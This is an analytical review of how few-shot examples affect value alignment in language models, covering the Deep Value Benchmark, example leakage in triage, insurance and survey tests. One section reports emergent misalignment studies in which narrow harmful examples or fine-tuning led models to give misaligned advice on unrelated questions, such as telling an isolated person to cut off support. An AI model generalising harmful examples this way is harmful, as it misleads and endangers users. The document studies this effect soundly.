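The examples in the Deep Value Benchmark fit both readings perfectly. Let $V$ be the hypothesis that the user chooses by value, $S$ the hypothesis that the user chooses by surface feature, and $D$ the choices in the prompt. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(V \mid D)}{P(S \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid V)}{P(D \mid S)} \times \frac{P(V)}{P(S)}.$$

If both hypotheses predict every choice in the prompt equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the examples leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. This is probably why the rate was 0.31 with the fewest examples (the paper gives both four and five as the number) and 0.30 with 20 or 40.

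The rate therefore measures which explanation a model favours when the evidence supports both equally. Favouring the feature is not obviously wrong, since people choose software by how often it interrupts them, and a lawyer might care more about regular updates than about whether an assistant prevents errors or corrects them. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-aligned choice is not always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rate.

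The explicit instruction is the paper's best evidence that the models were doing more than making a sensible guess. The rate rose only to 0.33 even when the models were told what to do if values and shallow preferences conflict. But the instruction did not name the user's value or say which features were shallow, and in the legal trial the two are hard to tell apart. One of the four examples presents regular updates as a form of transparency that helps prevent problems, so a model could reasonably conclude that openness was the underlying value and choose the assistant that reports often.

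The way the researchers produced the options may also have favoured the feature. They told the language model that wrote the options not to name the two values, but did not forbid it to name the features. In the legal trial, every option states how often the assistant reports, while the reader has to infer the value from phrases about pitfalls and inaccuracies. In the probe, the option meant to represent repairing past errors also promises to resolve "potential" errors, which sounds a lot like preventing harm.

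Human checks address only part of this concern. In one, Ashkinaze and colleagues told people which value a user preferred and asked which assistant the user would choose. People picked the intended assistant in 91 per cent of 200 trials, so the options express the values well enough for a reader who knows what to look for. In another, people read descriptions of the value and feature each option was meant to have, and matched them to the options with 98 per cent accuracy. This is weaker evidence that the options express the values, because people could have matched many of them by the feature alone.

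Language models scored 95 and 99 per cent on the same two tasks. Ashkinaze and colleagues infer that the models can recognize a value when someone names it but struggle to work out the value behind a set of choices. The results fit that account, but they also fit a model that identifies both the value and the feature and then predicts from the feature.

Nobody appears to have given people the models' task of reading the linked choices and predicting the next one. If people also followed the value only 30 per cent of the time, the models would seem to judge what a user wants much as people do. A human rate of 80 per cent would make the result much more worrying.

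The closest human comparison uses much simpler material. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) showed people two labelled sentences that differed in two ways, such as whether they mentioned an animal and whether they mentioned an outdoor place. When the instructions did not identify the relevant difference, people were right about half the time on most tasks. An ideal Bayesian learner would also perform at chance until an example separated the two explanations. But when the intended feature was negation, people were right every time, apparently because the word "not" stood out. People too can therefore favour one explanation when the examples fit both equally well, and a sensible person would not necessarily score 0.5.

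### Breaking the tie

A better test of the models' inference would add a few choices in which the user takes the preferred value despite the unwanted feature. Those choices would make $V$ much more likely than $S$, so a model that had only been guessing should switch to the value. The Deep Value Benchmark has no such condition, but Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tried one on text classification in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*.

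Si and colleagues prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 labelled texts in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one case, all the positive reviews were about films and all the negative ones were about restaurants. They then tested the models on texts where the two features predicted different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both models generally labelled the texts by sentiment rather than by features such as length or final punctuation, so models do not always rely on the surface feature.

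On tasks comparing two pieces of text, the original GPT-3 tended to follow shallow features such as shared words, but a version trained to follow instructions favored meaning. Training can therefore reverse the preference, so applying the Deep Value Benchmark's results to current systems is risky. The newest of its nine models dates from April 2025, and no replication on later models or published reply to the benchmark seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

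Examples that showed which feature to use helped the GPT-3 models less than they would have helped an ideal learner. When the examples were ambiguous, the original model followed the standard feature on 39.5 per cent of the conflicting texts, excluding the sentiment datasets, where the models already had a strong bias. Including examples that favoured the standard feature raised this rate by 12.9 points. The same change added 9.4 points to the instruction-trained version's 59.1 per cent. A few clear examples could only partly correct the biases of models of that generation, and a value alignment method that relies on five or ten examples could face the same difficulty.

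The basic design is older than few-shot prompting. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes training RoBERTa on sentences in which a grammatical property always coincided with a trivial one. "The" came before "a" in every sentence with label 1 and in no other. The paper concluded that pretraining can teach a model to prefer the grammatical property, but only with a great deal of data. This may help explain why GPT-3 favored sentiment over the competing feature, while models in the Deep Value Benchmark favored the surface feature over most values. People online constantly sort reviews into good and bad, but rarely sort assistants by whether they prevent errors or repair them.

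Researchers have also begun to control for associations that models learn in pretraining. *APM* (2026) tests whether an assistant learns a user's preferred style from earlier conversations. It assigns style preferences to user attributes at random, so a model cannot score well by relying on stereotypes about who likes which kind of answer. *APM* treats style as the target, whereas the Deep Value Benchmark treats it as a distraction. Both choices are valid, but a tester has to decide which features the test should measure before calling any of them a shortcut.

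### Harmful examples that change unrelated answers

Emergent misalignment is a model's tendency to behave badly in general after learning one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Researchers first observed it in models they had fine-tuned, for example on insecure computer code. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, produced the same effect by putting examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. Given 16 narrow examples, models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions in 1 to 24 per cent of cases.

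Lookup cannot explain these answers, because the prompt contains no answer to a similar question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this more strictly in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of an assistant recommending reckless investments or dangerous sports, then asked it 64 questions. Another language model scored each answer, and coherent answers that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment counted as misaligned. In one case, Gemini responded to a question about feeling isolated after moving abroad by recommending that the person cut off their social support.

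Because some of the 64 questions were close in subject to the examples, Liu and colleagues removed every question that touched on money, physical risk, medical safety, crime or people in acute distress. On the remaining 35, 28.6 per cent of Gemini's answers were misaligned after the financial examples and 31.4 per cent after the sports ones. When the prompt presented the same advice as documents to consult, the rates were 1.1 and 1.4 per cent.

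Several of the 35 questions were near-duplicates, which could have made the result look more consistent than it was. Liu and colleagues grouped the questions into 16 families and gave each family equal weight. The difference between examples and documents was still 28 points for finance and 27 for sports.

In the comparison with documents, both prompts contained the same harmful text, so a model that simply reused nearby wording should have been affected by both. Gemini instead changed its behaviour when the prompt presented the advice as something an assistant had done and left space for it to continue. Format alone was not enough either. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues told the model to continue in the style of the text it had just read. It gave misaligned answers 54 per cent of the time after harmful text and never after safe text of the same length.

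Liu and colleagues found the effect in Gemini and, less strongly, in Grok 4.1, but not in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. The last three models may still be able to generalize broadly from examples, since safety training could have taught them to resist harmful ones specifically. Harmless values would test this better, but the experiments did not include any.

Broad transfer can also depend on similarity. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned six models on harmful data and measured how far 822 test prompts lay from that data in the original model's internal representations. Prompts farther from the data drew less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which usually makes a correlation look stronger than it is for single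 prompts. Misalignment fell by about half on average when they rewrote the training data in a different format, such as code instead of advice, but kept its content.

If in-context examples work the same way, a value learned from triage cases would affect a new triage case more than it would affect a decision about kidney transplants. Accuracy would then fall gradually as the probes became less similar to the examples, even without any copying. But the pattern may not carry over to examples in a prompt, because Li and colleagues changed the models' weights, and they found no such relationship with distance when they used a prompt to give a model an evil persona.

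### What examples can transfer

The experiments on values and on misalignment suggest that few-shot alignment is more than lookup. Examples can shift a model's behaviour on questions that resemble none of them, at least in some models and for some traits. A model can therefore improve on held-out scenarios even when the prompt contains no near-duplicates of them.

They also make it hard to treat such a gain as proof that the model learned the intended value. The misalignment experiments did not set the harmful attitude against other traits of the examples, such as overconfidence or a taste for extreme solutions, and any of these could have carried over and produced a bad answer. The Deep Value Benchmark did create such a conflict, and the models usually followed the trait its designers considered unimportant. Recklessness in every sentence of the advice is also much easier to detect than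 one medic's view of who deserves treatment first.

No published experiment seems to combine the two designs by asking questions unrelated to the examples and also breaking the link between the value and the surface feature. A tester could do so by giving a model triage examples in which the more deserving patient always comes first, then asking about a queue for kidney transplants in which the more deserving patient comes second. A model that relied on matching cases would do no better than its zero-shot baseline. A model that learned to pick the first person would do worse, and only one that learned something like moral desert would do better.

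## Published tests that use decision scenarios, examined split by split

No published study that tests value alignment on decision scenarios appears to have measured how much its scores depend on siblings, but the studies' methods and results help narrow down how much lookup could explain. In two studies that put retrieved examples in a language model's prompt, the examples helped so little that lookup is unlikely to have had a large net effect. A study of health insurance choices probably gave one system, but not its competitors, hundreds of siblings for every probe. Research on battlefield triage reports larger improvements, but the models it compares differ in much more than the examples.

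### Small gains from retrieved examples

Adams and colleagues used two collections, the Moral Integrity Corpus and HelpSteer2. From the first, they kept the 2,325 questions that had at least two different chatbot replies, and drew a pool of 296 and a test set of 336 from these. HelpSteer2 contains 10,679 prompts, each with two replies that annotators had rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They drew 500 prompts for the pool and another 500 for the test set. They split both collections by question, keeping each question with its replies, so no question could be in both the pool and the test set. Neither the paper nor its appendices describe a check for reworded questions or a division by topic.

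They ran two small models with and without five retrieved examples, using two methods to choose a reply. The first was comparative regression, their scoring method. The second was direct prompting, in which the model reads a description of the target and names a reply itself. The table shows alignment accuracy in per cent, without examples and then with them. The regression figures are averaged over all possible targets, and the direct-prompting figures over a sample of 50 or 60.

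| Dataset and model | Comparative regression | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus, Llama 3B | 53.2 → 55.1 | 50.1 → 49.4 |
| Moral Integrity Corpus, Mistral 7B | 55.8 → 56.2 | 54.1 → 53.7 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3B | 54.4 → 55.2 | 51.1 → 48.5 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral 7B | 55.3 → 56.0 | 51.4 → 51.7 |

Lookup is easier with direct prompting, because each example ends with the letter of the reply that is correct for the current target. Yet the examples lowered accuracy in three of the four comparisons and raised it by only 0.3 points in the fourth. Near-duplicates may have been rare, or models this small may have made little use of them.

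For comparative regression, the decomposition of the gain gives a rough limit. The largest gain was 1.9 points. Suppose that a sibling in the prompt raised accuracy by 30 points, as in the invented triage dataset, and that examples did no harm on the other probes. The share $q$ of probes with a sibling in the prompt must then satisfy

$$30\,q \le 1.9,$$

which makes it 6 per cent at most. If the examples lowered accuracy on the other probes by 2.6 points, which is the worst result for direct prompting, the share could be about 14 per cent.

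The pools are small enough that a low share is plausible. If every test question had exactly one reworded version in the original collection, a pool drawn at random would contain that version for about 13 per cent of the test questions from the Moral Integrity Corpus and about 5 per cent of those from HelpSteer2. These figures are only approximate for the real pools, because Adams and colleagues sampled to represent every score level.

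Shared topics must be more common. HelpSteer2 covers about 1,000 topics, or ten to eleven prompts per topic, so more than a third of the test prompts would share a topic with at least one prompt in a random pool of 500. But a shared topic is a much weaker kind of overlap. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on texts that resembled the test items without duplicating them, accuracy hardly changed.

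An example that rewords a test question doesn't necessarily reveal the answer, because the scores belong to the replies, and a chatbot may answer the same question kindly once and callously the next time. The annotators' reasoning from the Moral Integrity Corpus could carry over, however, because Adams and colleagues include it in the examples. One example cites the rule that it is good to talk to your spouse about problems. If an annotator had applied the same rule to a reply in the test, the example would help the model score that reply. Calling this leakage would be harsh, since applying a moral rule to a new case is close to what the test is supposed to measure.

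The gains are less certain than Adams and colleagues suggest. They call the differences between their methods statistically significant because the standard error across all targets is below 0.1. But all 117,649 targets for the Moral Integrity Corpus reuse the same 336 questions and the same predicted scores, so averaging over more targets does not show how the result would change with other questions. For a single target, 336 questions give a standard error of about 2.7 points. Averaging over targets reduces that by an unknown amount, so a gain of 0.4 points could easily be noise.

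The paper's highest score, 68.4 per cent on HelpSteer2, came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using comparative regression with examples. The same model scored 57.2 per cent with direct prompting and no examples. The paper doesn't report a result for this model using comparative regression without examples, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 11-point difference came from the examples. The limit on lookup calculated above applies only to the two smaller models.

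Chen and colleagues tested examples differently, by asking people to rate the model's replies. They took their prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and language models. They kept conversations that participants had started with guidance to talk about values or controversial subjects, selected some at random, and divided them into 360 prompts for the pool, 150 for tuning and 75 for the test. They again held out individual prompts, and in describing the split they don't mention grouping prompts by subject or writer.

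They steered the models towards four groups of Americans: Republicans and Democrats who did or did not regularly take part in religious activities. For the pool and tuning prompts, 544 people rated five kinds of reply, ranging from a polite refusal to an outright opinion. The retriever then ranked each stored prompt $x'$ for a new prompt $x$ by

$$\bar d(x,x') = w_d\,d(x,x') + w_s\,g_{\text{stability}}(x') + w_c\,g_{\text{contrast}}(x') + c,$$

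where a lower value means a better example. The term $d$ measures how close the two prompts are in meaning. Stability is high when members of the group agree in their ratings, and contrast is high when each member clearly prefers some kinds of reply to others. Chen and colleagues chose the weights by linear regression, so that $\bar d$ would predict how much the group's preferences differed between the two prompts.

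In the final test, new participants rated replies from one to five without being told which system had produced them. The table shows the average difference in rating from the same model given no examples.

| How the examples were chosen and shown | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| By similarity alone, with the preferred reply | +0.019 | −0.051 |
| With the group measures, as an instruction | +0.019 | −0.111 |
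| With the group measures, as good and bad replies | +0.072 | +0.005 |

No method was significantly better than the others when Chen and colleagues pooled the four groups. With GPT-4o, non-religious Republicans preferred the best version of the new method to similarity alone by 0.16 points (p = 0.044), and religious Republicans preferred it by about as much (p = 0.051). These are two of several group comparisons, so the evidence for either difference is fairly weak.

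Some overlap between pool and test seems likely. Chen and colleagues note that even controversial conversations cover similar points of contention, and a random split will put some questions about religion on each side. But the test has no stored answer for a model to reproduce, because the participants judged a newly written reply. If a group prefers balanced answers to one question about God, the method is meant to give it a balanced answer to another.

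The fitted weights also suggest that very close matches do not explain the results. For the non-religious groups, the regression sometimes gave similarity a negative weight. If the pool had been full of near-duplicates, the closest prompt should usually have been the best guide to the group's preferences. Near-duplicates would also probably have helped retrieval by similarity at least as much as the new method, so they are unlikely to explain the new method's small lead.

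The new retriever also found examples whose ratings matched the group's preferences better, with the average mismatch for GPT-4o falling from 1.60 to 1.42. This result calls for more caution because Chen and colleagues measured it on the same 150 prompts they had used to fit the weights. They say the improvement should not be surprising. The overstatement is probably modest because there were only a few weights to fit, but the 75 test prompts are the fairer evidence.

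### Hundreds of siblings for one system

Datasets of individual decisions are difficult and expensive to create, so they tend to be small. In *Decision-Maker Alignment*, Sen, Weber and colleagues (2025) proposed extending existing datasets, using health insurance as their example. Their dataset has 20 base probes about the costs of a plan, such as the price of a specialist visit or the deductible (the amount a patient pays before the insurer contributes). Each probe offers four plan options, and variants of a probe differ in details such as family composition, medical history, type of job and sports.

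*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) used this dataset to compare a system that retrieves past cases with two language models. The expanded dataset contained 32,000 probes. The researchers excluded 8,000 that concerned a preference for having more alternatives, which left 24,000 about risk tolerance. Many of these had differed only in the excluded attribute and were now identical, so removing duplicates left 17,400. They then randomly drew 5,000 training probes and 1,000 test probes from this set.

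The split therefore held out individual variants. If the 20 base probes are about equally common, each has about 870 variants among the 17,400, and the training set contains about 250 siblings of every test probe. A random draw would then almost never leave a test probe without siblings in the training set. Removing exact duplicates does not change this, because variants that differ in even one detail count as distinct.

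It is unknown how many siblings are near-duplicates. Some details that differ between siblings, such as whether a couple play tennis, may not affect the correct choice, while others, such as a chronic illness, may change it. Mainali and colleagues do not report how often the retrieved cases came from the probe's own base question, or how often those cases had the same answer as the probe.

The case-retrieval system follows an earlier design for military triage. For each option $d$ in a new probe, it finds the most similar stored cases, using similarity weights that it learned from the training probes. Each stored case $i$ has a risk-tolerance value $t_i$ between 0 and 1. The system takes a weighted average of those values and picks the option whose average is closest to the target $t$:

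$$\hat t(d) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,t_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \hat d = \arg\min_d \left|\hat t(d) - t\right|.$$

GPT-5 and GPT-4 received no cases. Each model answered each probe five times with a prompt describing the target person and five times with prompts describing people with different risk tolerance. Each answer counted as a vote for the chosen option if it came from the target's prompt, and against that option if it came from another prompt. This voting method comes from Hu and colleagues, who used it for triage.

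Averaged over three imaginary people with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1, the case-retrieval system scored 0.892, GPT-5 scored 0.895 and GPT-4 scored 0.892. Siblings in the training set could have raised only the case-retrieval system's score, since the language models never saw that set. The published results don't show whether siblings raised it or the system learned something general about how cost relates to risk. If siblings raised it, the system would do worse than the language models on a new kind of insurance question, but if it learned something general, its score would hold up.

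Mainali and colleagues report that the language models were almost perfect for the two extreme targets but did worse for the moderate one. GPT-5's overall score of 0.895 implies that it scored at least 0.685 on the moderate target, and probably not much more. The case-retrieval system did better on that target. It was nearly perfect for the most cautious target and did better on the risk-tolerant target than on the moderate one, so given its overall score, it cannot have scored much above 0.84 on the moderate one.

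Mainali and colleagues conjecture that the two approaches may be learning in similar ways, because both do best with the cautious target and next best with the risk-tolerant one. A simpler explanation is that the extremes are easier. A very cautious buyer may nearly always want the option with the most protection, and a model can infer that from the word "cautious" alone. Mainali and colleagues note that a risk tolerance of 0.5 is hard to put into words. Stored cases can show which dollar amounts go with it.

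A sibling could therefore help most with the moderate target, and part of that help would be legitimate. A case about deductibles might teach the system what a moderate person accepts in general, or only which of four deductibles to choose. The random split cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

A split by base probe could test whether the case-retrieval system's lead on the moderate target depends on siblings, the other variants of the same base probe. The tester would remove all variants of one base probe from the training set, relearn the similarity weights from the other 19, and test the system on the removed variants, repeating this for all 20. The tester could reuse the language models' existing answers, which do not depend on the training set, and their scores on each base probe would show whether it was unusually hard. If the case-retrieval system kept its lead, it would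 have carried what it learned about risk from one kind of cost to another. If the lead disappeared, it probably depended on siblings, although underfitting could also explain the drop.

The labels complicate this test. The original dataset linked each option to one of four levels of risk tolerance, and Mainali and colleagues trained a neural network on those levels to calculate a value for every option in every probe. The network's errors may be similar across related variants. A case-retrieval system that averages the values of neighbouring cases could reproduce those errors, while a language model would have no access to them. To keep the held-out base probe fully separate, the tester would have to exclude it from the labelling network's training data too, or use the original four levels.

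The tie is also less precise than it would be with 1,000 independent probes. Like the invented triage dataset, the test set has about 50 variants of each of 20 base probes. If its intraclass correlation were also 0.3, a score of 0.89 would have a standard error of about 4 points. The difference between 0.895 and 0.892 is nine of 3,000 decisions.

Mainali and colleagues propose giving the language model domain-specific training data, particularly for the moderate target. If they keep the random split and supply the data as retrieved examples, siblings will enter the prompts, and the model could score higher either by understanding moderate risk or by finding the matching variant.

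### Triage tests that change several things at once

Much of the research on values in triage comes from In the Moment, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The models in the programme's early triage tests received no examples, so their scores contain no leakage from examples. Hu and colleagues introduced a dataset of 62 scenarios, which cognitive scientists wrote by hand. Twelve concern moral desert and only three concern protocol focus, the tendency to follow rules without making exceptions. Given only descriptions of the attributes, their best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, matched high targets 83.0 per cent of the time and low targets 86.4 per cent. *ALIGN* also reports only zero-shot results and lists few-shot methods as planned additions.

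Anyone turning these 62 scenarios into a few-shot test would still have to check for closely related scenarios, even though no template produced them. In one scenario, an ambulance crew has already loaded an armed robber when they learn that the shop clerk he shot is equally badly hurt. This scenario and the one about the thief and the person who tried to stop him both involve a choice between a wrongdoer and an innocent person. But the robber scenario tests continuing care, so a high target means staying with the robber. A model that applied "help the innocent one" from the thief scenario would get the robber scenario wrong.

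*ALIGN* shows how much a model can improve without examples. A model that is not told the target makes the same choice whether the target is high or low, so in a scenario with one option for each, it is right for exactly one of the two targets. The baselines in *ALIGN* accordingly average 50 per cent or just under. Adding a description of the target raised four models to between 66 and 75 per cent, so an improvement of 16 to 26 points over such a baseline can come entirely from telling the model what to aim for.

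This matters for the best-known figure from the later triage work, an average improvement of 31 per cent in alignment score, which Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues report in *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*. Their poster covers four attributes, including favouring members of one's own unit and favouring patients less to blame for the situation. The aligned system used comparative regression, with training scenarios as in-context examples.

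The baseline in this comparison asked a language model to choose a patient, guided by medical knowledge. It had no target, no definition of the attribute, no examples and no formula for picking the closest option. The 31 per cent reflects all four differences combined, and the poster does not report how much each contributed. The *ALIGN* results suggest that the target alone could account for much of it, although the two projects scored their models differently, so the figures are not directly comparable.

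The poster reports that examples reduced the error in the scores the model gave to each option, and it links lower error to better alignment. This is evidence that the examples helped. But the poster does not describe how the training scenarios differed from the test scenarios, so readers cannot tell whether the examples worked as a scoring guide or as close matches to the test scenarios.

The alignment score also makes copying harder to detect. The score is one minus the distance between the target and the average attribute value of the options the system chose. Suppose the target is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a system chooses an option with a value of 100 in one scenario and an option with a value of 0 in the next. The average is 50, so the score is perfect, even if the target person would have made the opposite choice both times. Errors from copying the wrong sibling could cancel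 out in the same way, but counting matches probe by probe would reveal them.

The introductory page of Kitware's *ALIGN System*, the public code behind this work, lists evaluation runs that combine comparative regression, in-context examples and a template. It also distinguishes training scenarios from evaluation scenarios. Some training scenarios have names such as "desert-1-train1" and "submarine-1-train1". If the evaluation scenarios reuse those settings under other names, the two sets would share settings, and possibly characters, even when kept separate.

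The page does not mention a rule that excludes examples that share the probe's scenario or characters. Such a rule would normally be in the program's code or settings, so its absence from an introduction proves little. It is unclear from the page and the published scores whether the triage runs applied one.

In a companion project, *Aligning a Large Language Model Protocol-Based Medical Triage Decision Making*, Veenhuis, Bray and colleagues asked a model to tag simulated casualties by urgency under three standard triage protocols. They ran 1,000 casualties through a program that models the body's response to injury and wrote a text description of each from the results. Prompts with examples produced better overall performance under all three protocols than prompts with the protocol alone.

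This baseline is much better for judging the examples, because both versions of the prompt contain the protocol. But the researchers do not say in the poster whether the example casualties were separate from the test casualties, or how similar they were. All the descriptions came from the same process, so most of the casualties could be siblings, as this report uses the term. The researchers plan to make the descriptions more varied in future tests.

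A protocol assigns a tag based on details such as whether the patient is breathing, so the model could copy the right tag only from an example casualty with the same decisive signs. Under two of the protocols, the examples made the model more likely to mark yellow casualties as red, which suggests that they did not simply supply the right tags. Veenhuis and colleagues suspect that the examples contained too few yellow tags. A split that held out whole combinations of decisive signs would show how much of the overall improvement remains without such matches.

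More recent slides from the programme report broader success but do not isolate the effect of the examples either. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports that aligned systems beat an unaligned baseline on all four attributes tested and on targets taken from real participants. In a study with 64 military medical personnel, people who had to delegate decisions preferred the aligned system to the baseline 85 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that people value the match, but they would value it just as much if the system had copied its choices from similar cases.

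The same slides describe a study of human decisions that could be adapted into a model test that is harder to pass by lookup. McVay and colleagues measured participants' attributes with written probes, then observed their decisions in a virtual-reality emergency. The written results predicted, among other things, the order in which participants treated casualties. A model given a medic's written answers as examples and asked to predict the same medic's actions in virtual reality would have far fewer close matches to rely on.

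### The studies side by side

The last column lists overlap that the described methods would allow, not overlap that anyone has measured.

| Study | Pool and test | How the system gets examples | Unit held out | Effect of the examples | Overlap that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues, Moral Integrity Corpus | 296 and 336 questions | Five by BERT similarity, covering every score level | One question with its replies | +0.4 to +1.9 points in regression; −0.7 to −0.4 in direct prompting | Reworded questions, shared moral rules |
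| Adams and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | 500 and 500 prompts | As above | One prompt with its replies | +0.7 to +0.8 points in regression; −2.6 to +0.3 in direct prompting | Reworded prompts, shared topics |
| Chen and colleagues | 360 and 75 prompts, plus 150 for tuning | Similarity plus two measures of group preference | One prompt | −0.11 to +0.07 on a five-point scale | Prompts on the same controversy |
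| Mainali and colleagues | 5,000 and 1,000 probes | Nearest stored cases; none for the language models | One variant | No separate figure | About 250 variants of the same base probe |
| Adams and colleagues, triage poster | Training and test scenarios, numbers not given | Relevant training scenarios | Not stated | Lower scoring error; no separate alignment figure | Shared settings or characters |
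| Veenhuis and colleagues | 1,000 simulated casualties; pool not described | Not stated | Not stated | Better under all three protocols | Casualties with the same decisive signs |
| McVay and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No separate figure | Unknown |
| Hu and colleagues; *ALIGN* | No pool; 62 triage scenarios | None | Not applicable | Not tested | None through examples |

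## Tests that use survey answers as examples

Opinion surveys are easy to turn into few-shot tests because each respondent has already answered dozens of questions about their views. A tester puts some of a person's answers in the prompt and asks the model to predict the others. The same design works for a country if the tester uses the majority answer to each question. In the studies below, past answers raise the accuracy of the stronger models by about 4 to 12 percentage points. But none of these studies describes excluding from the prompt all questions on the same topic as the one being predicted, so some of the gain may come from answers to nearly the same question.

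Surveys make near-duplicate leakage likely because they group related questions in blocks called batteries. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) lists items from the World Values Survey, which collects social, political and ethical views in many countries. One item measures confidence in the World Bank, and the next measures confidence in the World Health Organization. Others cover whether immigration increases crime and whether it increases the risk of terrorism. Questions in the same battery are closely related, like questions that share a triage template.

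### The respondent-by-question grid

Survey data form a grid with one row per respondent and one column per question. In this invented example, the tester wants to predict the missing answer.

| Respondent | Confidence in the World Bank | Confidence in the WHO | Immigration increases crime | Immigration increases terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | A great deal | ? | Disagree | Disagree |
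| Bogdan | None | None | Agree | Agree |
| Chitra | Quite a lot | A great deal | Disagree | Agree |

The missing answer has relatives in two directions. Amara's own answers to other questions lie along the row, and the closest is her confidence in the World Bank. Other people's answers to the same question lie down the column and show which reply is common. Each way of splitting the grid leaves different relatives available:

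| What the tester holds out | What the system can still draw on | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells | The person's answers to sibling questions, and other people's answers to the same question | Filling gaps in a finished survey |
| Whole respondents | Other people's answers to every question | Predicting new people on known questions |
| Whole questions | The person's answers to sibling questions | Predicting a new question on a familiar topic |
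| Whole topics | The person's answers on other subjects | Carrying a person's views from one subject to another |
| Respondents and topics together | Other people's answers on other subjects, plus a few from the new person | Predicting new people on new subjects |

A few-shot test can't hold out a respondent entirely, because the model must see some of that person's answers. Instead, the tester keeps the person out of any data used to train or tune the system, then puts a few of their answers in the prompt. In the strictest design, neither the training data nor the prompt contains anyone's answers on the tested topic.

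Topics vary greatly in size. *ACE-Align* (2026) counts 44 World Values Survey questions on social values and norms, 12 on religion, 10 on migration and 6 on economic values. Holding out migration would remove both immigration questions in the example above but leave the two on international organizations.

### What a person's other answers can reveal

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how much of an answer depends on the question and how much on the person. They write the answer of person $p$ to question $i$ as a sum of parts, which in symbols is

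$$y_{pi} = m_i + a_p + b_{pi} + \varepsilon_{pi}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the average answer to the question, and $a_p$ is the person's tendency to answer higher or lower than others across all questions. $b_{pi}$ is the person's stable departure on that question, and $\varepsilon_{pi}$ is whatever changes when the same person answers again.

They estimated these parts from Twin-2K-500, a survey in which about 2,000 people answered some questions twice, typically four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer, they attributed 54.8 per cent of the remaining variance to $b_{pi}$, 6.4 per cent to $a_p$ and 38.8 per cent to noise. Most of the reliable differences between people are therefore specific to the question. These differences are hard to predict from a general description of a person, but an answer to a sibling question can help a lot.

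A person's earlier answer to the identical question recovered 58 per cent of the question-specific part. GPT-4.1-mini, which had the person's other survey answers but not that one, recovered about 10 per cent. The first figure shows roughly how much a model could recover by looking up the answer to an exact copy of the question. A near-duplicate would probably reveal less, although one from the same sitting might reveal more because the person would have answered both questions in the same mood.

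This weakness may not show in accuracy scores. Ahn and colleagues compared language models with a baseline that predicts each person's answer from the average of other people's answers. The baseline scored higher in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. On Twin-2K-500, the baseline scored 75.6 and the model 72.7, while people scored 81.6 at reproducing their own earlier answers. Information about the person could therefore raise the baseline's score by only about six points.

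In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) define the room for personalization as the gap between the score of a model that treats everyone alike and the limit set by people's own consistency. In one collection of rated summaries, the majority choice matched each of five annotators 81 to 87 per cent of the time, so a few-shot method could score well there without learning anything about the individual.

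The closest thing to a test on both new respondents and new topics uses SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments, each with its own participants. Ahn and colleagues scored a model that an earlier team had fine-tuned on 170 of the experiments. The squared correlation between predicted and actual departures from the average answer was 7.57 per cent on the training experiments and 0.73 per cent on the other 40. An untuned GPT-4o-mini scored 1.50 and 1.77 per cent on the same two sets, so the fine-tuned model's advantage disappeared when both people and questions were new. The training experiments may include answers the model learned from, which would make the drop larger than the drop between a random and a grouped split.

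### Past opinions in the prompt

Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) ran the best-known early test of using a person's opinions as examples, in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*. They used OpinionQA, a dataset of US opinion polls that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) assembled for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. For each of 15 topics, they took 100 people, put a fifth of each person's answers in the example pool and tested a version of GPT-3 on the rest. The retriever chose the past opinions closest in meaning to each probe. In the second column of figures below, an answer counts as right if it falls on the correct side, so "very likely" and "somewhat likely" are treated as the same answer.

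| Information in the prompt | Exact answer, per cent | Correct side, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None about the person | 43 | 62 |
| Demographics and ideology | 47 | 65 |
| The same, plus up to 16 unselected opinions | 51 | 69 |
| The same, plus the 3 most relevant opinions | 53 | 69 |
| The same, plus the 8 most relevant opinions | 54 | 70 |
| The 8 most relevant opinions alone | 52 | 68 |

Giving the model a person's opinions raised exact accuracy by seven points over using demographics and ideology alone. Opinions not selected for relevance accounted for four of those points, so much of the gain did not depend on finding the closest match. Selecting relevant opinions helped the model find the exact answer but hardly improved how often it chose the right side. A sibling question with the same answer scale would have this effect, because it shows whether the person tends to tick "essential"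 or "important but not essential". Dropping irrelevant opinions could have the same effect.

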